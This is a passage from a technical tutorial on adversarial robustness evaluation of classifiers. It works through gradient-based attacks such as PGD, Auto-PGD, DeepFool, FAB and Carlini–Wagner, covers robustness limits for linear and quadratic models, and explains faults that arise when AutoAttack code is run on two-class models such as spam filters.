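For logistic regression, the step pushes every feature against the true class, so the margin falls by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. By the definition of the dual norm, no change within an l-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the margin further, so the step is optimal if the inputs aren't restricted to a range. In the two-feature example, a budget of 0.5 lowers the score from 5 to 1.5. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.5, is (−0.375, −0.5) and lowers the score only to 1.875.

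This makes robustness unusually easy to measure. A correctly classified input survives every attack within the budget if its margin is above $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Otherwise, an attack can push it to the boundary. An evaluator can therefore compute the exact robust accuracy by counting the inputs above this threshold. A failed attack on a linear model also certifies that the input is robust within the budget, which is not true of neural networks.

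Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after a step with a budget of 0.25. That is much worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing, and swapping the model's two labels would have made it right on 99% of the attacked images.

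A budget of 0.25 is large for photographs, and the changes are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so a shift of a quarter of the range doesn't hide which is which, and people can still read the digits. The attack adds a pattern given by the sign of the model's weights, in which people see no connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

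The formula also lets someone train a linear model directly against its worst case. The loss for an input with margin $m$ becomes

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon\|w\|_1)}\right),$$

with no need to generate any altered images. It resembles l1 weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights by adding a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. The difference is that here the penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades once the model has comfortable margins, while ordinary weight decay keeps pushing the weights down.

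### Why many small changes add up

The budget limits the change to each feature separately, but the score adds up the effects of all the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if a model has $n$ features and its weights have an average size of $m$, the attack moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. This total can be large even when each pixel changes too little for anyone to see.

Random changes of the same size move the score much less, because their effects mostly cancel. If every feature moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the average change in the score is zero and the standard deviation is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. With 784 features, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the coordinated change moves the score by 3.92, while random signs typically move it by about 0.14. The coordinated change can flip the classification of an input with a score of 3.5, but a random change would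 have to be 25 standard deviations from its average to do the same.

More features don't necessarily help the attacker. Suppose we double an image's resolution by replacing each pixel with four identical copies, and split the pixel's weight equally among them. The scores and the l1 norm of the weights, $\|w\|_1$, stay the same, so the l-infinity distance to the boundary does too. The attacker gains only if the extra features make $\|w\|_1$ grow faster than the scores.

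Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compare random and worst-case changes in l2. They draw a sphere around an input and enlarge it until 1% of random points on it get the other label. For a linear model with $d$ features, they prove that this radius is between about $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary. The radius grows with $\sqrt{d}$ because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length affects the score.

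Treating that useful part as normally distributed gives a sharper estimate of $\sqrt{d}/2.33$, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. The estimate is about 12 for a 784-pixel digit and 24 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on linear support vector machines. The average worst-case change was 0.08 for handwritten 4s and 5s and 0.04 for photographs of airplanes and automobiles, while the average random radius was 0.97 and 0.94, respectively. The images were all scaled to an l2 length of 1, so random noise nearly as large as the image flipped only 1% of the answers.

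For other norms, the gap depends on how the model spreads its weights. Franceschi and colleagues show that in l-infinity it is proportional to $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This ratio is $\sqrt{d}$ if all the weights have the same size, but 1 if the model uses a single feature, because there is no noise in other features to cancel out its effect. Their predictions closely matched, over a wide range of norms, the amount of noise that a linear classifier separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 could withstand.

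Training on random noise doesn't protect a model much either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a neural network that recognised all ten digits. Without special training, it misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The rate was 86.2% after training with one kind of random noise and 90.4% after training with another. Training on images altered by the attack lowered the rate to 17.9%.

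### Robustness and the distance between the classes

Could better training make a linear model robust? Fawzi and colleagues show that the data sets a limit that no training method can get past. They measure robustness as the average l2 distance from an input to the boundary. In a linear model that makes no errors, this distance is $f(x)/\|w\|_2$ for inputs in the positive class and $-f(x)/\|w\|_2$ for inputs in the negative class. If the classes are equally common and have averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the constant $b$ cancels and the average distance is

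$$\frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{2\,\|w\|_2} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|_2.$$

On average, inputs can't be further from an accurate linear model's decision boundary than half the distance between the class averages. The limit is looser if the model makes errors.

Class averages are often close together in image tasks. Photographs of cars show them from every side and in every colour, so their average is a blur that looks much like the average of another class. A linear model may still separate the classes by some faint difference, but the attacker only has to erase that difference.

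Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. They brighten every pixel by a small amount $a$ in the vertical-line images and darken every pixel by $a$ in the others. A linear model that adds up the pixels classifies every image correctly from brightness alone, without detecting which way the line runs. Each image is $a\sqrt{d}$ from the model's boundary, which is the best any error-free linear model can do here. For 2 by 2 pixel images with $a = 0.05$, that distance is 0.1, a change that is hard to see.

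A quadratic model can do better because it multiplies pixels together. For the 2 by 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues use a score that factors into

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_4$ are diagonally opposite pixels, and so are $x_2$ and $x_3$. The score is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one. Adding the same brightness to every pixel has no effect on it, so the attacker has to change the line itself. The cheapest way is to make two opposite pixels equal by moving each of them by 0.5, which is a change of about 0.71 in l2, seven times what the linear model needed.

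Quadratic models have a limit too, but it depends on the average products of pairs of features instead of the averages of single features. Two classes can have nearly the same average image and still differ greatly in which pixels tend to be bright together. A quadratic model could therefore be both accurate and robust, but training isn't guaranteed to find one.

The experiments bear this out. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine and four with curved boundaries on each of two tasks, and estimated the average smallest l2 change that flipped a training image:

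| Model | 4 v 5: test error | 4 v 5: smallest change | Airplane v automobile: test error | Airplane v automobile: smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the more flexible models were more accurate and harder to attack. On the photographs, the quadratic model had a lower error rate than the linear one but was no more robust, even though its theoretical limit was 0.87, compared with 0.06 for linear models. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that none of the models had captured what distinguishes an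 airplane from an automobile, and that better training might help.

The figures for the curved models are also less reliable than those for the linear one. No closed formula gives the distance for the curved models, so Fawzi and colleagues searched for small changes, and they acknowledge that their search may not find the smallest. Part of the flexible models' apparent advantage on the digits could therefore come from the search working less well on them.

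## Attacking a two-class neural network step by step

A neural network's decision boundary is usually curved, so the formulas for linear models don't give the nearest point on it. Near any one input, though, the score is almost linear, and its gradient plays the role of the weights $w$. White-box attacks therefore compute the gradient, take a step that would suit a linear model, and repeat from the new point.

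Most of the compute goes to forward passes through the network, which compute the score, and backward passes, which compute its gradient. Projected gradient descent and Auto-PGD keep the change to the input within a fixed limit. DeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that flips the predicted class. These three appear below in order of increasing compute.

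A model with two features is small enough to attack by hand:

$$f(x) = x_1^2 - x_2 + 0.75$$

The input $(1.5, 0)$ has a score of 3. Its true class is the one with positive scores, so the margin $m$ equals $f$. The features have no limits. The boundary is the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2 + 0.75$. Minimising the squared distance to it gives $(0.5, 1)$ as the nearest point, at an l2 distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414. An evaluator of a real network wouldn't know this distance, but here it shows how far off each attack is.

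### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes an input, its true label, a norm and a budget $\epsilon$. At each step it moves down the margin and then returns to the budget if it has left it:

$$x^{k+1} = P\big(x^k - \eta\, d^k\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $d^k$ is the sign of $\nabla m$ for an l-infinity budget or $\nabla m$ divided by its length for an l2 budget. With two classes, cross-entropy gives the same direction. $P$ projects the point back into the allowed region. In l-infinity, it clips each feature to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. In l2, an attacker can shrink any change longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ and then clip the point to the valid range, which cannot lengthen the change.

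The attack stops when the margin turns negative or when it runs out of steps. The settings are the step size, the number of steps and the number of starting points. With an l2 budget of 1.5 and steps of 0.5, PGD finds an error in the example on its fourth step:

| Step | Point | Score | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.03, 0.16) | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.38) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
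| 3 | (0.20, 0.70) | 0.08 | 1.48 |
| 4, before projection | (0.01, 1.17) | −0.42 | 1.89 |
| 4, after projection | (0.32, 0.93) | −0.07 | 1.50 |

On a real network, a run can stall at a point where the margin is small but still positive. Evaluators therefore repeat the attack from several random points inside the budget, and count the input as robust only if every run fails. With ten starts of 100 steps each, a robust input requires 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, but evaluators can stop early if a run succeeds.

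Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters. They attacked networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and for some images they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

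Similar losses across runs don't prove that any run found the worst case, since every run might stall at the same level. Croce and Hein later found signs of such stalling when they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Across the seven step sizes they tried, the loss tended to level off below what Auto-PGD reached.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD removes the step size from the list of settings, so that the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. Each step costs one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD, but the update also keeps part of the previous move:

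$$z = P\big(x^k - \eta\, d^k\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, which is long enough to cross the whole allowed region. The attack then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent towards the end. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

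- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
- The attack didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

At the checkpoint after step 22, for example, the attack needs at least 17 improvements to keep its step size. Whenever it halves the step size, it also returns to the best point it has found. The long early steps explore the allowed region, and the shorter later steps refine that point.

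These rules only compare pairs of loss values, so the usual two-class losses all lead Auto-PGD along the same path. Replacing any loss $L$ with $\varphi(L)$, where $\varphi$ is a smooth function with a positive slope everywhere, also leaves the path unchanged. The gradient keeps its direction, and $\varphi(a) > \varphi(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so the number of improving steps and the best point stay the same, and Auto-PGD halves its step size at the same checkpoints.

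Rounding can break this equivalence. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, calculating the cross-entropy directly as $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ gives exactly zero once the margin is above about 17. The attack then can't measure any improvement from one step to the next, and the gradient may also round to zero. Croce and Hein showed that PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective against a CIFAR-10 model because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. It worked much better after they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers. On a two-class model, using the margin as the loss avoids the problem.

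Auto-PGD is usually stronger than PGD, though not by much on average. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models, and Auto-PGD with the margin loss beat the best of six versions of PGD on 37 of them. Average robust accuracy was only about one percentage point lower under Auto-PGD than under the PGD version that most often did best. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had defences that distort gradients, and a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best on those.

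### DeepFool

DeepFool has no budget. At each step, it replaces the curved boundary with the straight one that the current gradient implies, and moves to the nearest point on it. For a two-class model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the l2 formula for linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$r = -\frac{f(x^i)}{\|\nabla f(x^i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x^i), \qquad x^{i+1} = x^i + r$$

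The attack stops when the score changes sign. Because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, the attack multiplies the total change by $1.02$ at the end. When the change is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each step is $-f\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f)/\|\nabla f\|_1$.

In the example, the gradient is $(2x_1, -1)$, which is $(3, -1)$ at the original input. Its squared length is 10, so the first step is $-\tfrac{3}{10}(3, -1) = (-0.9, 0.3)$. Two more steps bring the score close to zero:

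| Step | Point | Score | Gradient | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 0) | 3 | (3, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.81 | (1.20, −1) | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.63) | 0.16 | (0.40, −1) | 1.44 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.003 | (0.29, −1) | 1.56 |
| After the 2% stretch | (0.12, 0.78) | −0.02 | | 1.59 |

DeepFool's change is 12% longer than the smallest one. The stretch accounts for only 2 percentage points of that, and the rest comes from the path DeepFool takes. At the original input, the first feature affects the score three times as strongly as the second, so DeepFool mostly lowers the first. At the nearest boundary point, the two features matter equally, and the smallest change moves each of them by 1. But DeepFool has already lowered the first feature by 1.35, and its update rule doesn't correct for this. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the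 current straight boundary, but steps in different directions don't add up to the shortest route from the start.

The overshoot matters to an evaluator with a budget of 1.5. The evaluator would count this input as robust based on DeepFool's distance of 1.59, even though PGD found an error within the budget.

The example also shows why the stretch is necessary. The score curves upwards, so it lies above its tangent, and every step stops just short of the boundary. A program that tests for a sign change before applying the stretch would keep stepping until rounding error ended the loop.

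Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class version of DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, applied in many variables. Newton's method finds a zero quickly but doesn't look for the nearest one. They acknowledge that DeepFool may therefore miss the smallest change, but they believed its results were good approximations because they were smaller than those of earlier attacks. On a small MNIST network, DeepFool's average change was 20% of the image's l2 length and took 0.11 seconds to compute, compared with 25% and more than 4 seconds for the attack by Szegedy's group. This comparison doesn't show how close DeepFool's changes were to the minimum.

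### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack uses DeepFool's linear approximation of the decision boundary, but also biases each step towards the original input. With two classes, there is only one boundary to approximate, so FAB can skip the step of selecting the boundary that appears nearest, which it needs when there are more classes.

At each step, FAB computes two changes. One, $\delta$, takes the current point to the approximate boundary by the shortest route, as in DeepFool. The other, $\delta_{\text{orig}}$, takes the original input there. The next point is a weighted average of the two destinations:

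$$x^{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\big(x^i + \eta\,\delta\big) + \alpha\big(x + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is slightly above 1, so that the attack crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it. The weight on the original input is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\delta\|+\|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|},\; \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

The pull weakens as the current point approaches the boundary, because the approximation is accurate only near the current point and may be poor between there and the original. FAB also accounts for the valid range while computing both changes, using Hein and Andriushchenko's exact method, whereas DeepFool clips afterwards.

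When FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues from there, so that it can follow the boundary to a closer point. After a set number of iterations, it takes the closest misclassified point it has found and searches the line between that point and the original for where the label changes. An evaluator can then restart FAB from a random point half as far from the original as the closest misclassified point so far.

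One cycle of FAB improves DeepFool's answer in the example. Moving 10% of the way back from $(0.12, 0.78)$ to the original input gives $(0.26, 0.71)$, where the score is 0.11. The formula then gives $\alpha = 0.07$. With $\eta = 1.05$, the next point is $(0.26, 0.83)$, which the model also misclassifies. The change has shrunk from 1.59 to 1.49, so an evaluator with a budget of 1.5 would now count the input as an error.

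The pull also helps on real networks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* tests FAB on an MNIST model trained to resist l-infinity attacks. With the same number of restarts, FAB found more errors with $\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$ than with $\alpha_{\max} = 0$, which leaves only the backward step.

Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the final line search adds three forward passes per start. FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying the score by 10 multiplies both $f$ and $\nabla f$ by 10, and the factors cancel in every step, so very large logits alone don't protect a model from the attack. Scaling the score doesn't change DeepFool's step either.

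### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turned the minimum-norm problem into a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for the model's answer. They considered only targeted attacks, but *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives the untargeted version. With two classes, it becomes

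$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the required lead, as before. The second term stops rewarding the attacker once the wrong label has that lead, so the attack can then concentrate on making the change smaller. The constant $c$ sets how much the model's answer matters compared with the size of the change.

In the example with $\kappa = 0$, calculus puts the minimum at $x_1 = 1.5/(1+c)$ and $x_2 = c/2$, as long as the score stays positive. When $c = 1$, the minimum is $(0.75, 0.5)$, where the score is 0.81 and the attack fails. When $c = 2$, it is $(0.5, 1)$, the true nearest point. For larger $c$ the minimum stays there, but the search may have more trouble finding it, because the objective gives much more weight to changing the answer than to keeping the change small.

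The right $c$ varies between inputs and models, so the attack runs the minimisation for several values. It raises $c$ after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the smallest successful change from any run. In an MNIST experiment, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded for $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a change within 5% of the best one found with any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

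*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* lists common settings: nine search steps, a starting $c$ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. These can fail without warning. If the program doubles $c$ after each failure, the ninth step uses only 0.256, which is too small for the worked example, so the attack would find no error at any distance. Shrinking the model's scores can cause the same failure, because halving them doubles the $c$ required. If $c$ was still rising when the search ended, an evaluator should treat the search as unfinished.

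The attack also needs to keep features in their valid range. Carlini and Wagner do this with a change of variables:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

Any value of $w$ gives an $x'$ between 0 and 1, so the attacker can adjust $w$ freely. They preferred this to clipping after each step, which can interfere with methods that use information from earlier steps, such as those with momentum. Pixels of exactly 0 or 1 correspond to an infinite $w$, so the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) shrinks the values slightly before converting them.

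Carlini and Wagner do the minimisation with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good changes but took longer. They also tried seven functions for the second term and had the most success with a difference of logits. With two classes, all seven depend only on the margin, but the choice still matters because the attack balances the function's slope against that of the size term. A function based on probabilities is almost flat when the model is confident, so the attack barely moves from the original input unless $c$ is very large.

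The repeated runs make this attack slow. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing $c$ to save time, but this skips the search that makes the changes small.

### Newer minimum-norm attacks

Later attacks avoid the outer search over $c$ by adjusting the balance within a single run. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an l2 attack, steps along the gradient and then rescales the change to a chosen radius. It shrinks the radius if the model misclassifies the changed input and enlarges it otherwise. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) extends the idea to other norms. Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) and ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method, use a weighted sum like Carlini and Wagner's but update the weight during the run. σ-zero minimises the l0 norm, which is the number of features that change.

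*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts Auto-PGD in the same way. This version sets its first radius with the linear distance formula, which gives $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, in the worked example. It then moves the radius towards the size of the best change after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius and is still halved at the checkpoints.

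Until recently, each paper introducing an attack ran its own comparison, often with different models and different numbers of passes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 passes per input. For each input, it recorded the smallest change that any attack found. It scored each attack by how closely its curve of robust accuracy against budget matched the curve for these smallest changes, with 100% for a perfect match. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents the same benchmark as a way to check whether robustness tests are reliable, with a leaderboard that accepts new attacks.

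For l2 changes on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD both scored 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in one library and 32.3% in another, which put it among the five worst results. It used about 500 passes in the better library, compared with nearly 2,000 for DDN. DeepFool stops once it crosses the boundary, so it can't use the passes left over. These scores are relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so an attack could score 100% even if all of them missed a smaller change.

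Nearly all of the best attacks made the step length independent of the gradient's length, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size. The best attacks used momentum or Adam only occasionally.

Different implementations of one attack can also give widely different results. On CIFAR-10 with l1 changes, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version about 26%. The Toolbox version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Auto-PGD with l2 changes scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two versions used different losses. If the loss explains the gap, and both losses depend only on the margin when there are two classes, then rounding should be the only source of the gap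 in a two-class model.

Scionis and colleagues looked for the combination of attacks that gives the best results for a given number of passes. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run that most improves the average score per extra pass. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per input at the standard budget, the l2 combination found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and robust accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than under AutoAttack. The l-infinity combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average.

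Part of the extra effort would be redundant on a two-class model. Of the 12,000 passes in the l2 combination, 4,700 go to runs aimed at particular wrong classes. With only one wrong class, these runs would mostly repeat the others, and the evaluator could use those passes for new starting points instead. Neither benchmark included a two-class model, so the rankings might differ on one. Both used only images, although *TabAttackBench* (2025) covers DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on tabular data.

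### Fixed budget or minimum norm

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, so one run covers every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack shows only whether it found an error within $\epsilon$. Suppose a filter classifies five emails correctly and a minimum-norm attack finds errors at distances of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.2. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 1 and 20% at a budget of 2.

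A fixed budget makes sense when the threat model specifies one or when the evaluator wants to compare a result with a published figure. It also suits an attacker who wants a confident error, because PGD can keep lowering the margin after the label changes, while a minimum-norm attack tends to finish near the boundary unless $\kappa$ is above zero. Adversarial training usually uses a fixed budget too. For example, Mądry and colleagues train their networks on the altered inputs that PGD produces.

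A minimum-norm attack is the better choice when there is no obvious budget to test, or when the evaluator wants to rank several models. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of l2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. Reversals were less common above the standard budget, and for l-infinity they found just one pair of models whose order changed only above that budget.

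An evaluator can also get distances from a fixed-budget attack by repeating it with a smaller budget after each success and a larger one after each failure. Cinà and colleagues did this with Auto-PGD, and it tied with DDN as a result. However, repeating the attack is slow. On ImageNet with l1 changes, Auto-PGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took about three times as long.

Researchers often summarise minimum-norm results by the mean or median distance. When an attack fails on an input, it returns no distance. Leaving out the failed inputs makes the model look less robust than the attack's results suggest, since they may be the hardest to flip. Treating each failure as an infinite distance fixes this for the median, as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs, but it doesn't work for the mean, which becomes infinite after a single failure.

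More searching can only lower a model's curve, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model without finishing the test. The remaining passes could not reverse that result, but an attack outside the chosen set might lower the old model's curve below the new one's.

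## Faults when many-class attack code is run on two classes

AutoAttack is the standard evaluation in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. AutoAttack's default settings assume at least ten classes. On a two-class model, they can crash the program, and some obvious fixes make the model look more robust than it is.

The standard version runs four attacks in order:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with no target, for 100 steps from one starting point.
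- Auto-PGD on a ratio of logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
- FAB, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's outputs but no gradients, for 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original input. Each attack runs only on inputs that withstood the earlier ones, and an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. An input that withstands all four goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps, 1,800 of them in targeted runs.

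### A ratio with no third logit

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss so that multiplying all the logits by a constant would not change it:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Logits of 50, 30 and 10 give the same value. The targeted form also uses the fourth-highest logit:

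$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Croce and Hein changed the denominator to keep the loss from becoming constant. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

A two-class model has neither a third nor a fourth logit, so the program fails with an index error. Replacing the third logit with the second removes the error but makes the loss useless. While the model is right, the ratio is

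$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_y - z_t} = -1,$$

and once the model is wrong, it is 1. The gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary, so the attack never leaves its starting point. The run finishes normally and reports high robust accuracy.

Another repair is to add eight dummy classes with a constant logit of, say, −1,000. The code then runs, but eight of the nine targeted runs do nothing. Each of those eight targets a dummy class, which again makes the top and bottom of the targeted ratio equal, so the loss is constant. If both real logits can fall below −1,000, a dummy class can also have the highest logit, and the program will count an error that the real model cannot make.

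It is better to leave the ratio out. It helps by removing the effect of the logits' scale, but with two classes, Auto-PGD on the raw margin already follows the same path at any scale.

### What AutoAttack does today

Early versions did not explain the index error. In September 2021, the project added automatic checks for cases that the standard version may not suit, according to the *AutoAttack* documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020). One check compares the number of classes with the chosen attacks and their number of targets. If they don't fit, it prints a warning but leaves the list of attacks unchanged.

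Auto-PGD on cross-entropy runs first, and it works with two classes. If it flips every input, the program stops and reports a robust accuracy of 0%. If any input survives, the program moves on to the targeted ratio and crashes. Only models that seem to have some robustness therefore trigger the crash. Anyone who reports the last figure printed before it is reporting the result of one attack from one starting point.

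The other ready-made versions of AutoAttack, "plus" (which takes more compute) and "rand" (for randomised defences), also fail because they include the ratio loss. An evaluator has to use the "custom" version and choose the attacks by hand. The Croce and Hein documentation gives an example that suits two classes: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and untargeted FAB, with two starts each. Square Attack also works. Results from this selection are not standard AutoAttack results, so a report should list the attacks.

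Targeted FAB works on two classes if the evaluator sets the number of target classes to one. At the default of nine, the code tries to target a second wrong class, which doesn't exist, and fails. Untargeted FAB also takes little compute on two classes. Croce and Hein avoided it because it needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of compute with 1,000 classes.

As of September 2025, the code had last been changed in May 2024, according to the *auto-attack* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Other libraries have copied the fault. Torchattacks' version of the targeted attack defaults to ten classes. Setting this to two correctly reduces the number of targets to one, but the loss still looks up the third and fourth logits, so the attack still crashes.

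### Outputs in the wrong form

A crash at least alerts the evaluator. Mistakes in the model's output format often don't cause one.

**One score instead of two logits.** Attack code usually takes the column with the highest value as the predicted class, so if the model outputs a single column, the prediction is always class 0. On a test set of 500 legitimate emails labelled 0 and 500 spam emails labelled 1, the code counts all the legitimate mail as correct and all the spam as wrong before the attack starts. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the cross-entropy and its gradient are zero. The program then reports 50% accuracy, 50% robust accuracy and a 0% attack success rate at any budget.

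The remedy is a small wrapper that turns the score $s$ into two logits. Using $0$ and $s$ gives the right labels and probabilities, but $-s/2$ and $s/2$ are safer because of rounding. Using $-s$ and $s$ would keep the labels the same but double the margin, so an attack that requires a margin of $\kappa$ would stop too early.

One fault is giving the attack probabilities instead of logits. AutoAttack's documentation specifies logits, but many models end with a softmax or sigmoid layer. If the attack code applies softmax again, it treats the difference between the two probabilities as the logit margin. This difference can't exceed 1, so the model never appears more than 73% confident. The predicted labels don't change, so the mistake is easy to miss.

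Using probabilities instead of logits harms the attack by shrinking its gradient. The difference between the two class probabilities has gradient $2p(1-p)\,\nabla m$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class and $m$ is the logit margin. At a margin of 10, this gradient is already about 11,000 times smaller than the gradient of the logit margin, and it can round to zero for more confident inputs. Switching the loss from cross-entropy to the margin doesn't help, because the code computes that margin from probabilities too. AutoAttack checks the range of the outputs and prints a warning if they look like probabilities. The model has to return its logits directly, since a probability that has already rounded to 1 converts to an infinite logit.

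Attack code that compares two logits puts the decision boundary at a score of 0, even when the classifier uses a different threshold. Suppose a filter blocks mail above a spam probability of 90%, which is a score of about 2.2. If an attack lowers a spam email's score from 4 to 1, the filter lets it through, but the code records a failure. If an attack raises a legitimate email's score from −1 to 2, the filter still delivers it, but the code records a success. The measured robustness is therefore too high for spam and too low for legitimate mail.

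For a threshold probability $\theta$, the wrapper should first subtract

$$\tau = \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

from the score. To test the wrapper, an evaluator can compare its labels with those of the deployed filter, making sure to include emails with scores between 0 and 2.2. Checking the saved results against the right threshold afterwards is not enough. AutoAttack and Torchattacks both return the original input when an attack fails, so the altered email with a score of 1 is gone.

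The input format can cause similar faults, because many two-class detectors take tables of features instead of images. AutoAttack's documentation specifies image-shaped arrays with values from 0 to 1. Torchattacks treats an ordinary table as a single image and clips every value to that range. A word count of 3 becomes 1, and this change may exceed the budget and can flip the label without any attack. The evaluator has to scale the features to between 0 and 1, convert the budget to the same scale, and undo the scaling inside the wrapper.

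### Confident answers and rounding

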